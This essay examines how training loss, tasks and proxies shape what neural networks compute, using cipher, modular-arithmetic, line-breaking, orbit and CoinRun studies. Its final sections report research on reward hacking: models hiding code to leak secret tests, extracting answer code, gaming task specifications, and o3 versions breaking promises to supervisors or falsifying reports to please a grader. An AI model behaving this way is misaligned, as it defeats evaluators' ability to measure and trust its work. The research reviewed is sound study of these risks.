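If a network estimates the first factor perfectly, every wrong decoding scores zero, however common the sentence is. But suppose it estimates the first factor as 0.6 for the right answer and 0.1 for a wrong one, and the wrong answer is a sentence ten times as common. The wrong answer then scores higher, by 1 to 0.6. McCoy and colleagues used this reasoning to predict that models would make more mistakes when the right answer was unusual text, which no one would have expected from the description "decodes ciphers". Their tests of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 matched the prediction.

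The training text is also limited. Most long passages occur only once, with one continuation, so the data do not show how often other continuations would have followed. A network could lower its training loss by memorising the text. How it handles a new passage depends partly on its architecture and how it was trained.

Inputs from outside the training distribution cause a different problem. Suppose we give the coin predictor 100 tosses of a third coin, which lands heads with probability 0.6, and they come out as 60 heads and 40 tails. Since *d* is 20, the formula gives almost exactly 0.9. The average loss on the next toss is then 0.98, compared with 0.69 for a predictor that always predicts 0.5. Predicting 0.9 is a serious error if the network's task is to estimate how often a coin lands heads, but it is correct if the task is to work out which of the two training coins produced the string.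 A real network might not even predict 0.9, because neither training coin is at all likely to produce 60 heads in 100 tosses, so training would hardly ever have tested it on such a string.

### What training selects for

Philosophers who derive functions from history have begun to apply the same approach to training. Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, uses Nicholas Shea's account, on which a system's tasks depend on the processes that made its behaviour stable. Shea lists natural selection, contribution to an individual's persistence, and learning from feedback. On his account, an outcome of a behaviour is a success if outcomes of that kind helped create or strengthen the disposition to behave that way. For a language model, training is the obvious candidate for such a process.

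Williams imagines that Poland moves its capital from Warsaw to Kraków and that, for a short while, few people know. A model trained before the move still outputs "Warsaw". That answer is wrong if the model's task is to name capitals, but right if its task is to give the most probable next word, because most people would still write "Warsaw". He concludes that a model that has only been pretrained has the second task. Pretraining would not have penalized an answer merely for being false.

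Sober's distinction between selection *of* and selection *for* supports him. Pretraining would have produced different weights if only the text had been different, but the same weights if only the capital had been different. There was selection for matching the text, which produced true answers as a by-product to the extent that the text was true.

This applies to the network as a whole, but a part of it might still have the job of keeping track of actual capitals. Williams imagines a model continuing a passage by someone who is bad at geography. The model could start from the right capital and then adjust its answer to suit the writer, or it could rely only on which names usually occur together. To find out which, he proposes altering the network's internal states so that they correspond more closely either to real geography or to patterns of word use, and seeing which change improves its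 predictions more. Word use can differ from geography, since "Australia" may well occur more often with "Sydney" than with "Canberra". He says that for a model with only pretraining, the researcher should measure improvement by how probable the answers are in the text, not by whether they are true.

Coelho Mollo and Millière distinguish a model's proximate function, which is predicting the next token, from ultimate functions that it fulfils by doing so. They argue that later training on human feedback can add the ultimate function of making true statements, since people rank the model's answers partly by honesty and these rankings are used to change the weights. Williams reaches a similar conclusion. But the test that counted against truth in pretraining is also a problem for this conclusion. If all the raters thought Sydney was the capital of Australia, training would favour "Sydney". Training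 selects for what raters judge to be true, and often for what a second network estimates they would judge to be true. Raters who check the facts can keep these judgements close to the truth, but careful writers can do the same for pretraining text, so the difference between pretraining and training on feedback seems smaller than either account suggests.

More speculatively, Coelho Mollo and Millière suggest that pretraining alone can give a model tasks that involve more than words. Their example is a network trained on records of a board game. They think the most efficient way to predict the next move is to learn the rules, so the network acquires the function of predicting legal moves. The appeal to rules goes a little too far, because if the recorded players had all broken a rule in the same way, training would have favoured predicting the illegal move. The position of the pieces is a better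 candidate for what the network has to track, because players choose their moves by looking at the board, whether or not they follow the rules.

The board also differs from the capital of Poland in that the capital can change while people go on writing "Warsaw", whereas a complete and accurate record of the moves determines where every piece is. A network that predicts from such a record therefore has all the information it needs to work out the position.

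## What networks trained on prediction have learned to compute

Whether we describe a network by its loss or by a task matters only if the two descriptions lead us to expect different things, and researchers have found several cases in which they do. Some gave language models problems with a single right answer and looked at what made the models fail. Others trained small networks on data from a source they had designed, so they knew which task the data posed.

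### Likely and unlikely answers

A shift cipher replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places further along the alphabet, so the steps for decoding are the same for every message. McCoy and colleagues predicted that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 would still make more decoding mistakes when the right answer was unusual text. To test this, they took 100 sentences from a news site and used another language model to replace some of the words with unlikely ones of the same length. They then shuffled the words in the altered sentences to make even less likely text, such as "Are their jungle of dogs a yet climbing own?"

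GPT-4 correctly decoded 51% of likely sentences from a cipher that shifts each letter by 13 places, but only 13% of unlikely ones. When it had to reverse a list of words, it was right 97% of the time if the result was a likely sentence and 53% if it was an unlikely one. Some of its wrong answers were fluent. It decoded one message as "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet" instead of "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning". In one counting example, it answered 30 for strings of both 30 and 29 letters, and the number 30 is much more common in text than 29.

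Both models also did better when the task was more common. They were much better at decoding a shift of 13 than a shift of 2, although a shift of 2 is no harder. People on internet forums use a shift of 13 to hide spoilers, and it is about 60 times as common in internet text as a shift of 2.

These results favour the account based on prediction and the training text over the description "decodes ciphers". The user asks the network to decode ciphers, but its task in training may have been different. People who post coded messages usually encode something sensible, so a network that has to predict such posts, and cannot decode them perfectly, will predict better if it favours sensible messages. Its task is then closer to guessing what someone probably wrote, and GPT-4's errors fit that task quite well.

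These percentages are for GPT-4, a model from 2023, and do not describe current models. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, repeated some of the tests on o1-preview, which OpenAI had trained by reinforcement learning to write out its reasoning before answering. Its accuracy on the cipher ranged from 47% for the least likely messages to 92% for the most likely. It did almost as well on rare versions of tasks as on common ones. For example, it formed acronyms from the second letters of words with 99.9% accuracy, compared with 100% for first letters, though using second letters took far more tokens. Differences in accuracy between common and rare versions reappeared on harder examples, such as sorting words that all began with *i* into reverse alphabetical order. McCoy and colleagues concluded that a complete account of a model has to consider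 all the kinds of training it received.

Other cipher tests found a similar pattern. *Strategy-Induct* (2026) cites an earlier finding that GPT-4 and Llama 3.1 405B decode the common shifts of 1, 3 and 13 well and other shifts less well. It also reports that prompts with an explicit strategy help most with the less common shifts. In *Towards Contamination Resistant Benchmarks* (2025), GPT-4o decoded at most 36% of messages without error when the shift was 12. When asked to decode the nonsense words "udnler coptzh" with a shift of 3, it correctly turned the second into "zlmqwe" but turned the first into the English word "ranker" instead of "rakibo".

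*A Quantitative Study of Sustained Focus in Large Language Models* (2025) gave newer models, including GPT-5 and Grok 4, tasks such as replacing letters, and found that accuracy fell sharply once the output passed a certain length. *Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth* (2026) found reasoning models far more precise than ordinary ones, but both kinds made more errors after earlier errors. We would expect this from a text predictor, since a passage with some mistakes probably contains more, but it could also mean only that some problems are harder than others. Neither result shows whether likely answers still have an advantage, which testers can detect only on problems hard enough for a model to get some of them wrong.

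### Adding on a circle

A problem with far fewer possible inputs makes it easier to separate the training loss from the task. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers, the kind of network used in most language models, to add numbers modulo 113. This is like adding hours on a 113-hour clock, so 100 + 50 gives 150 − 113 = 37. Training used about 3,800 (30%) of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers.

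A network can bring its loss on those pairs close to zero by memorising the answers or by learning to add. The two solutions give the same outputs on the training pairs but different ones on the remaining 8,900 or so. The study's main network memorised first. It soon answered every training pair correctly but did badly on the rest, and its accuracy on those rose to nearly 100% only after about 10,000 passes through the data. Researchers call this kind of delayed improvement grokking.

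By examining the weights, Nanda and colleagues worked out how the final network adds:

1. It places each number on a circle. The number *a* gets the angle *wa*, where *w* = 2π*k*/113 and *k* is a whole number called the frequency. The network represents the angle by its sine and cosine.
2. It adds the two angles by multiplying and combining these values:

   cos(*w*(*a* + *b*)) = cos *wa* cos *wb* − sin *wa* sin *wb*

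   sin(*w*(*a* + *b*)) = sin *wa* cos *wb* + cos *wa* sin *wb*

3. It gives every possible answer *c* a score of

   cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*)) = cos(*w*(*a* + *b*)) cos *wc* + sin(*w*(*a* + *b*)) sin *wc*

This is 1 for the right answer and lower for all others. A sum above 112 needs no special treatment, because a full turn brings an angle back to where it started.
4. It repeats this for several frequencies and adds the scores.

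The network used five frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. With a single frequency, some wrong answers would score almost as high as the right one. With *k* = 14, an answer that is 8 too high scores 0.998, because 8 × 14 = 112 is one step short of a full turn. If all five frequencies count equally, the same wrong answer scores about 1.4 in total, compared with 5 for the right one.

Three results support this account. A sum of these five waves accounts for 95% of the variation in the network's scores. Removing any of the five frequencies from the scores raised the loss considerably, while removing everything else lowered it by 70%.

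Describing the network as one that "adds modulo 113" correctly predicts thousands of answers that training never scored, which we could not predict from its low loss on the training pairs. But for thousands of passes through the training data, that description would have been wrong even though the training loss was already very low. The network changed because of weight decay, a part of the training procedure that steadily shrinks the weights. Addition needed smaller weights than memorising did, and the networks did not generalise without weight decay or something similar. If we include the pressure towards small weights in the selection criterion, the criterion does favour addition, though we can see this only if we already know that the answers in the data are sums.

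The change was also more gradual than the accuracy suggests. The mechanism for adding developed between about passes 1,400 and 9,400, while performance on new pairs stayed poor. Weight decay then removed the memorised answers. During the transition, the network contained parts of both solutions, so describing only one would have left out some of what it was doing.

Later work varied the loss and the architecture. In *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026), a diffusion model, which learns to remove noise from images, did the same kind of sum with images. Despite the different loss, it too learned periodic features and combined them using trigonometric identities. *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers* (2024) notes that other researchers found networks without attention that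 add without these identities. Attention is the mechanism by which transformers combine information from different positions. As with the coin predictors, more than one algorithm can solve the same task.

Modular addition may also be an unusually simple case. *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (2023) hypothesises that only two kinds of circuit, memorising and generalising, matter for the loss in this problem. Predicting ordinary text allows many partial solutions, and GPT-4's handling of ciphers seems to be one of them.

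### Beliefs about hidden states

In the coin example, the best predictor behaved as if it worked out how likely each coin was. Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, looked for such probabilities inside trained transformers. Their training data came from processes that move between hidden states and emit a token at each move. A belief state is the list of probabilities that the best possible observer would give to the hidden states after seeing the tokens so far. When token *x* arrives, the observer changes belief η to

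η′ = η*T*⁽ˣ⁾ / (η*T*⁽ˣ⁾**1**)

For each pair of states, the matrix *T*⁽ˣ⁾ contains the probability of emitting *x* and moving to the second state when starting from the first. **1** is a column of ones, so the denominator is the total probability of *x*, and dividing by it makes the new probabilities add up to 1.

One process had three hidden states, so each belief state was a point in a triangle, with each corner representing certainty about one hidden state. The points for all possible strings form a fractal, which Shai and colleagues could calculate from the process alone. They then used linear regression to look for this fractal on a plane in the 64-dimensional space of the transformer's final internal states, and found it. It appeared gradually during training, and was still there when they fitted the regression to 20% of the data and plotted the other 80%. When they shuffled which belief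 went with which input, the plotted points collapsed to the centre of the triangle.

This result is evidence about the form in which the network holds its information. If a network for the coin example kept only the number of heads minus the number of tails, a linear regression would recover the probability of each coin less well, because that probability is a curved function of the difference. But the fractal helps little in choosing between loss and task, because in this process belief states that are far apart also lead to very different next-token probabilities. A network that represented only its next prediction could therefore show much the same pattern.

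In a simpler process, two different belief states can give the same prediction for the next digit. The process repeats 0, then 1, then a random choice of 0 or 1, and the observer starts without knowing where in the cycle it is. After "01", the observer knows that the random digit comes next. After "10", the next digit is equally likely to be the fixed 0 or the fixed 1. The next digit therefore has a 50% chance of being 0 in both cases, but the digit after that is certain to be 0 in the first case and has only a 25% chance of being 0 in the second.

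The second experiment used a process that emits two random binary digits and then a third that is 1 if they differ and 0 if they match. Many of its 36 belief states have the same next-token prediction. Shai and colleagues measured the distances between the transformer's representations of these states. These distances closely matched those between the belief states themselves (R² = 0.95, where 1 is a perfect fit), but matched the distances between next-token predictions much less well (R² = 0.31).

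Describing the network's task as inferring the hidden state predicted these extra distinctions, but describing its output at a single position did not. The distinctions help the network reduce its loss over a whole string because they affect later predictions, though it could have reached the same loss by recomputing them from the earlier tokens each time. The main weakness of the evidence is that the match appeared only when the researchers combined activity from all the layers, which gives a regression more freedom. A regression also shows only that information is present, not that the network uses it.

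### Where to break a line

Researchers can test whether a network uses a piece of information by altering that information and seeing what changes. Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026) used this method in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, which the AI company Anthropic first published in October 2025. They studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts line breaks in documents with a fixed line width, such as old emails and some source code. The model learned this skill from ordinary text. To predict where a line will break, it needs to know how many characters are already on the line, how wide the lines are and how long the next word is. It has to work these out from its input, a list of numbers that identify tokens.

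The researchers rewrapped prose to widths between 15 and 150 characters. By the third line, the model predicted line breaks in the right places at every width. In one passage with a width of 50, the last line had reached 42 characters and the next word was "aluminum". That left eight characters, but the word needed ten with a space and a full stop, so the model predicted a line break. When the next word was "tin" instead, which fit, the model predicted "tin".

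The model represents the character count as a position along a twisting curve, which six dimensions are enough to capture. Ten features each respond to a range of counts, much as "place cells" in an animal's brain respond to particular locations. Attention heads, the components that look back at earlier tokens, compare this count with the width of previous lines. Each head in effect rotates the curve so that the head responds most strongly when a certain number of characters remain, and several heads with different settings together give a precise estimate. Near the end of the model, the number of characters remaining and the length of the next word lie in nearly perpendicular directions, so a single flat boundary can separate words that fit on the line from words that don't.

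Gurnee and colleagues changed whether the model predicted a line break by replacing the part of its state that represented a count of 42 characters with the average for a different count. Deleting this six-dimensional part had a large effect on the loss only where the next token was a line break. These interventions give much stronger evidence than a regression that the model uses the count.

From the loss alone, we would expect the model to predict line breaks well if they are common in its training text. We would need to analyse the task to expect the model to represent a character count, because characters do not appear in the formula for the loss. But the analysis was only a rough guide. The researchers made little progress at first by looking for the quantities they expected, partly because one was a mixture of position and line width that the model does not represent cleanly. They made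 progress after an automatic method had divided the model's activity into features. Once they understood one of the heads, they correctly predicted that there would be others, but they based that prediction on the algorithm.

The model's mistakes also depend on its training text. Inserting "@@" into the aluminum passage disrupted the predicted line break, even though the line length stayed the same. In records of code changes, "@@" can mark a place to start counting from, and heads that normally attended to the previous line break now attended to "@@" as well. The researchers tried 180 pairs of characters, and most had a moderate effect. Most of those with a strong effect were related to code or used as separators. Describing the model as counting the characters on a line does not predict this error. As in the electric fish's error with metal spheres, the model relied on a cue that is useful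 in its usual surroundings.

The model also does not do everything that would minimise its loss. The best predictor would shift the probability of every word too long for the line to the line break. Claude 3.5 Haiku does not seem to do this, and relies more on the length of its most likely next word.

*Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (2026) reports that deleting a helix-shaped representation of the character count had little effect on line breaking at normal line widths, though errors increased as the lines got wider. A model may therefore have more than one way to place line breaks, and it may not depend mainly on the neatest representation.

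### Planetary orbits

A description of a network's task can also overstate what the network computes. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) simulated planets orbiting suns under Newton's laws and trained a transformer with 109 million weights on 20 billion tokens to predict the planets' positions. Its predictions for new solar systems were excellent, with an R² above 0.9999.

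They tested whether the network had learned Newtonian mechanics by training it a little further on small sets of new data. The correct outputs in these sets depended only on the masses, relative positions and relative velocities, which determine what happens next in Newton's theory. A network that already organised orbits by these quantities should use them to generalise from the new data. This network often gave similar outputs for very different physical situations and different outputs for similar ones.

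They also trained it to predict the force of gravity on each planet, which should follow

*F* = *Gm*₁*m*₂/*r*²

for masses *m*₁ and *m*₂ at a distance *r*. They then used a program to search for a formula that fitted its answers. On five samples of solar systems they got five different formulas, all of them nonsensical. In one, the force was proportional to cos(cos(2.19*m*₁)). When they gave the correct masses, positions and velocities to a comparison model, the same search found Newton's law.

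The comparison was not entirely fair, because the transformer received positions but no masses. A planet's mass hardly affects its path around a much heavier sun, but it does affect the force on the planet, so the transformer may have lacked some of the information it needed. The missing masses cannot explain the whole failure, though, because three of the five formulas leave out distance, which the transformer could have worked out from the positions.

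In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) attribute much of the failure to how Vafa and colleagues encoded the positions. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and made each bin a separate token, so at the start of training the network had no information that neighbouring bins were close together. Even after training, it had only a rough map of space, and it could not have calculated the force without accurate distances. Liu and colleagues gave their own transformers the coordinates as ordinary numbers and added noise to the past positions during training to stop small errors from building up.

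What these transformers learned depended on how many past positions they could use:

| Past positions available | Fit for the shape of the orbit (R²) | Fit for the force (R²) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | about 0.998 | about 0.9 |
| 2 | about 0.9 | about 0.999 |

With 100 positions, a network can fit an ellipse and continue along it, as Kepler might have done. With only two, it doesn't have enough points to find the ellipse directly. For short time steps, Newton's laws give the next position as roughly

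**r**ₜ₊₁ ≈ 2**r**ₜ − **r**ₜ₋₁ + **a**(Δ*t*)²

where **a** is the acceleration due to gravity. The first two terms continue the motion in a straight line, so the network has to work out the last one, which depends on the force. Analysing the problem in this way tells us which quantity to look for inside each network. The prediction error alone tells us only which network does better, and that was the one with 100 positions.

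A network that predicts orbits more accurately therefore need not represent gravity more clearly, which is a serious objection to the idea that good prediction will reveal the laws behind the data. The objection doesn't apply to task descriptions in general, because "fits an ellipse and continues it" is also about planets rather than the loss, even though it describes a different task from calculating forces. Liu and colleagues speculate that only a network that calculates forces could cope with situations very unlike its training data. Their test was also easier in one way, because they kept the strength of gravity the same in every orbit, whereas Vafa and colleagues varied the masses.

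Vafa and colleagues found clearer evidence in the board game Othello that the training loss shapes what a network computes. They took a network trained to predict moves and trained it further to report the whole board. When it reported the wrong board, the legal next moves on that board often still matched those on the true one. In their main test, networks of several kinds also tended to treat two boards alike if both allowed the same next moves. This pattern makes sense if training on the next move preserved mainly what the next move depends on, but we would not expect it if the networks' task were to keep track of the pieces.

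This could be consistent with the experiment on random digits, although the two seem to conflict because the transformer in that experiment kept distinctions that made no difference to its next prediction. Shai and colleagues looked for information anywhere in a finished network, while Vafa and colleagues tested what a network would learn from a small amount of new data. A network could contain the complete board and still rely on only part of it when learning something new.

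## Networks trained on reward

Reinforcement learning gives an agent only a reward for what it did, whereas the training data for the Othello games and the planetary orbits contained the right answer at every step. The agent usually doesn't receive the reward as an input, and its outputs are actions, not estimates of the reward. In both respects, reinforcement learning is closer to evolution than prediction is. An agent that cannot observe its reward must respond to something that correlated with reward in training, just as our ancestors responded to sweetness and not to fitness itself.

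### The coin at the end of the level

*Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced CoinRun, a simple video game for testing how well agents cope with levels they have not seen. In the original version, a character starts at the far left of a level, avoids monsters and other obstacles, and collects a single coin at the far right. The coin is the only source of reward.

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, rewarded agents for reaching a coin and trained them on 100,000 levels where it was always at the right-hand end. When tested on levels with the coin in a random place, the agents still avoided obstacles but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end. Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralisation, where an agent keeps its skills in new surroundings but uses them for something other than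 what its training rewarded.

An agent that only runs to the right will often hit the coin by accident, so the number of coins it collects can be misleading. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023, *CoinRun*) repeated the experiment, and their agent got the coin in 59.13% of 50,000 test levels. A crude program that always moved right and sometimes jumped got it in 55.50%. Armstrong and colleagues think the trained agent may have done slightly better only because it had learned to avoid monsters and lava. In one level, the trained agent kept jumping against the right-hand wall with the coin in view behind it. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022, *Goal Misgeneralization*) ran a cleaner test by making the coin invisible, and their agent earned almost the same reward as before.

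In the training levels, "get the coin" and "go to the right-hand end" fit the reward equally well. The character does both or neither, so an equal reward for reaching the end would have matched the coin reward in every training episode and produced the same weight updates. Designers who wanted a race to the right, and rewarded that, would have ended up with the same network if they had used the same random numbers. The reward therefore cannot explain why the agents learned one and not the other. Langosco and colleagues suggest that training tends to favour proxies that are simpler to detect or that give feedback more often.

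Designers can separate getting the coin from going right by varying the coin's position in training. Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin at random in just 2% of training levels greatly improved the results, though the difference in reward was small. An agent that always goes right and gets a moved coin about 55% of the time would miss 45% of the reward in 2% of the levels, or 0.9% of the total. Shah and colleagues varied the coin's position within the rightmost 20% of each training level, and their agent then went for coins anywhere in a level. A little variety was not enough when Langosco and colleagues trained agents to find cheese in the upper right corner of a maze. The agents kept using the corner as a guide until the cheese's position had varied over quite a large region.

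Even the description "goes right" needed testing, because the agent might have been heading for the wall at the end of the level. When Langosco and colleagues made the wall permeable, the agent went straight through it all 114 times it got there. But the critic, a part of the system that estimates future reward and helps train the part that acts, gave its highest values just in front of the wall. Its estimates did not discernibly depend on whether a coin was visible. "Goes right" therefore describes only the part of the system that chose the actions.

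In another of their games, agents earned reward by opening chests, and each chest used up one key. Chests outnumbered keys two to one in training. When Langosco and colleagues reversed the ratio, agents routinely collected every key before opening the remaining chests, although they needed only half the keys. Some agents even tried to collect the pictures in a corner of the screen that showed the keys they already held. When keys were scarce, collecting them had been a good proxy for earning reward, and it gave the agent something to aim for well before it opened a chest.

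An agent may follow a proxy even if it can observe its reward. Shah and colleagues studied an agent that had to visit coloured spheres in an unknown order. In training, it was accompanied by a partner that knew the order. They then replaced this partner with one that visited the spheres in a wrong order. The agent kept following the partner and losing points, even though its inputs included the negative reward. Following had nearly always worked in training, so the agent probably had little chance to learn what a falling score meant.

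### The task, a proxy or the reward

We could describe the CoinRun agent as getting coins (the intended task), going right (a proxy) or pursuing reward. Its behaviour when the coin is moved is evidence against the first description and for the second. Like "spreads genes" for the frog, "pursues reward" doesn't predict what the agent will do in a new level, because the agent's inputs don't indicate what the designers reward.

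A language model can receive that information, because text can describe how a grader, the program or network that computes the reward, scores its work. Suppose developers train a model to repair faulty programs, and the grader runs a set of tests on each repair. The descriptions then predict different behaviour:

| Description | The tests are sound | The tests have a loophole | The model learns that the grader now scores only layout |
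|---|---|---|---|
| Repairs programs (intended task) | Repairs the program | Repairs the program | Repairs the program |
| Makes tests pass (proxy) | Repairs the program | Uses the loophole | Makes the tests pass |
| Pursues reward | Repairs the program | Uses the loophole | Improves the layout |

A model that uses a loophole is not following the intended task, but we can't tell from this whether it is pursuing reward. To find out, we have to change what the model believes about the grader.

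### Whether reward becomes an aim

Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, argues that agents will not in general come to pursue their reward. He calls an agent a reward optimiser if it reliably prefers getting the reward without completing the task to completing the task without getting the reward.

In Turner's example, a person presses a button whenever a robot puts rubbish in a bin. Each press strengthens the computations that led the robot to do so, such as those for recognising rubbish and moving towards it. Turner thinks that if the robot later discovered what the button does, it would have no reason to press it, because training has never strengthened any computation aimed at the button. The robot might even avoid the button, since pressing it could make the robot care less about rubbish.

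Turner argues that training that selects agents for high reward need not produce agents that aim for reward. By the same reasoning, evolution would have produced organisms that aim for inclusive fitness, because it selected for inclusive fitness, but it did not. Selecting for reward also selects for anything that always accompanies reward. If an agent's goal is the only red object around, selecting for reaching the goal selects equally for reaching red objects.

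The reply shows that selection for reward need not produce a reward optimiser, but it does not show that such an agent is unlikely. Turner says one could arise if an agent already thinks "this will be rewarding" and acts on the thought, because training will then strengthen that way of deciding. He sees no more reason to expect such thoughts early in training than thoughts about turning the wall blue. That claim is plausible for a robot that starts with arbitrary weights, but less so for a network that has already learned from human writing about rewards. Turner says he has not analysed agents that start from a pretrained language model. He also allows that training on many different tasks might favour thinking about reward, because it would help with every task, while each specialised skill would help with only a few.

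### The analogy with evolution

Other researchers use the same fact about evolution as a warning. Langosco and colleagues point out that people care more about food and love than about the number of their descendants, and they expect difficult training goals to have many such proxies. They trace the comparison to informal discussions in 2016 or earlier. In 2019, Evan Hubinger and colleagues developed the concern in a paper on mesa-optimisation, where a trained network searches for ways to achieve some objective. In the analogy, evolution corresponds to the training process and the human brain to a network that has learned to plan. People use their ability to plan for their own ends, such as having fewer children, and a network might likewise plan for something other than its training goal. Langosco and colleagues stress that their experiments do not demonstrate mesa-optimisation, since an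 agent can learn to go right without planning.

Hubinger and colleagues conclude from the analogy that a system may end up with a different objective from the one its designers trained it on, and Turner concludes that it need not pursue reward. These conclusions are compatible, since both rest on the fact that a selection criterion can differ from the aims of whatever it shapes. We can't tell from the analogy which aims a particular network will have.

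Critics say that evolution is the wrong process to compare with training. *Two Notions of a Goal* argues that the comparison doesn't help explain how people get their goals, because people are born with very few and learn the rest from feedback during their lives. The Astral Codex Ten post makes a similar objection about prediction. If the critics are right, the counterpart of reinforcement learning is reward-driven learning in a person's brain.

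That comparison is less favourable to Turner. He thinks most people would choose the pleasure of pizza without the pizza over pizza without the pleasure, unless they were really hungry. He also accepts that some people strongly value reward for its own sake. He is unsure how pleasure relates to the brain's reward signal. If the two are closely related, learning from reward does lead people to pursue reward to some extent, though they also become attached to other things, such as dogs and friends.

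### Exploiting the grader

Much of the evidence about language models concerns reward hacking, which means exploiting a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the task. METR (2026), which evaluates AI models, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had run in the same setup. In one task, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about secret tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that contained details of the expected answer.

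The cheating had a large effect on METR's estimate of the model's ability. METR estimates the length of the tasks that a model completes half the time, measured by how many hours they take skilled humans. The estimate was about 11.3 hours when METR counted cheating as failure and more than 270 hours when it counted cheating as success. METR did not consider either figure robust. It also believes that the wording of prompts and instructions can affect how often a model cheats.

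Other developers' models do this too. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) cites METR's finding that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 tried to hack the scoring in about 80% of its attempts at one early set of tasks. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) found that all the frontier models it tested exploited flaws in how their tasks were specified. Grok 4 did so most often, and Claude models least. It also found that reinforcement learning for reasoning substantially increased the rate. This suggests that reward contributes to the behaviour, but the models could have learned either a collection of tricks or a general interest in the score.

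Models may differ in how readily they generalize reward hacking. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* used about 750 coding problems with 26 types of exploit, and reports that getting models to learn reward hacking was harder than expected. Qwen 3 models tended not to generalize it from one coding problem to another, whereas GPT-OSS models generalized it much more readily.

MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues (2025), in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, gave a pretrained model knowledge of hacking strategies and then trained it on tasks that Anthropic uses for its own models. They report that learning to hack these tasks can lead to "egregious emergent misalignment", meaning serious misbehaviour that nobody had trained for. A narrow trick for passing tests would not explain this misbehaviour, and the pursuit of reward would not explain the cases where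 it could not improve a score. Training seems to have changed the model in some broader way.

### Changing what a model believes about its grader

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) from Apollo Research and OpenAI ran a test that can distinguish a fixed habit from the pursuit of a score. They define reward-seeking as the degree to which a model's behaviour depends on what it believes its grader rewards. They tested versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points during reinforcement learning, before any safety training.

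They trained two copies of each version on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and memos. In one copy's documents, the grader rewarded finishing the task at any cost, while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. The other copy's documents reversed these preferences. Each copy then had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, although it could complete its coding task only by using it. The table shows how often each copy broke the promise:

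| Version of o3 | Believes the grader rewards completion | Believes the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The difference between the two cases in how often the model broke the promise grew from 16 percentage points in the early version to 78 in the late one. A model with a fixed habit of finishing tasks would break the promise equally often in both. Højmark and colleagues found the same pattern in a second test, where the model had to falsify regulatory reports to succeed.

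They also instilled beliefs about trivial matters of style, such as whether the grader preferred single or double quotation marks. On average over 14 coding tests, later versions sided more strongly with the grader over users, OpenAI's leadership and an invented European law. Results changed comparatively little during training when the documents set two of these other authorities against each other, so the increase did not simply reflect a greater tendency to follow whatever the documents described. The increase was clear on two of the four main tests and mixed on the other two.

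The same method links reward hacking to beliefs about the grader. Redwood Research had trained two models to hack tests. The one based on gpt-oss-120b shifted by an average of 86 percentage points towards the grader's preferred way of writing a loop, compared with 33 for the original model. The one based on Kimi K2.5 shifted by an average of 15 points, compared with 2 for the original.

This evidence has some weaknesses. The documents about honesty described situations much like the promise test, so the late version may have been recalling examples rather than applying a general belief. Højmark and colleagues also checked their method on models they had trained to please a particular authority. It worked for models trained to please the grader or the leadership, but on three of the four tests a model trained to please users still leaned slightly towards the grader. The results for o3 come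 from intermediate versions without safety training, and may not apply to the model OpenAI released.

### Reward or the grader's approval

The late version of o3 is better described as doing what it believes the grader wants than as following any fixed habit. But in training, whatever the grader preferred also earned reward, so the grader's approval is itself a proxy for reward. The promise test was not part of training, and no reward depended on it. The late version may have pleased the grader there as people eat sweet things when they don't need the calories. A test could distinguish pursuing approval from pursuing reward by convincing a model that the grader will still judge its work but that developers will discard the score. A model that pursues reward should then stop deferring to the grader.

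Højmark and colleagues' definition doesn't require this separation. It counts a monitor that watches a model after training as a grader, and it covers both models that value approval for its own sake and models that seek approval to avoid modification.

Some individual responses do seem to fit Turner's definition of a reward optimiser. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, a shorter account by the same researchers, describes a late version of o3 that a user asked for a random odd number. Stray text in the prompt indicated that a grader rewarded even numbers, and the model answered 4. The researchers picked this example to illustrate the behaviour, so it doesn't establish the reliable preference that Turner's definition requires. *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* gives some evidence of a trend, in which a model increasingly favoured hints about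 reward over direct instructions as reinforcement learning continued.

Models often mention the grader in their written reasoning. On tests designed to reveal reward-seeking, the early and late versions of o3 did so in 30–32% of transcripts, and took actions aimed at the grader in 39–42%. In an earlier study by Apollo Research and OpenAI (September 2025), some versions of o3 frequently searched for and read the grading program. But a model can also take the grader into account without writing about it. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that Claude Opus 4.8 showed internal signs of awareness of a grader in about 5% of sampled training episodes, even where the prompt did not mention grading and the model wrote nothing about it. Anthropic also intervened on Claude Fable 5's internal representation of the grader, which changed the model's behaviour and lowered its reward in training.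 As with the character count in line breaking, this suggests the model uses the information.

Awareness of graders also makes a model's good behaviour harder to interpret. In one transcript, a model chose the users' preference over the grader's because it had concluded that the real graders would reward that choice. The choice is consistent with both doing the intended task and pursuing reward.

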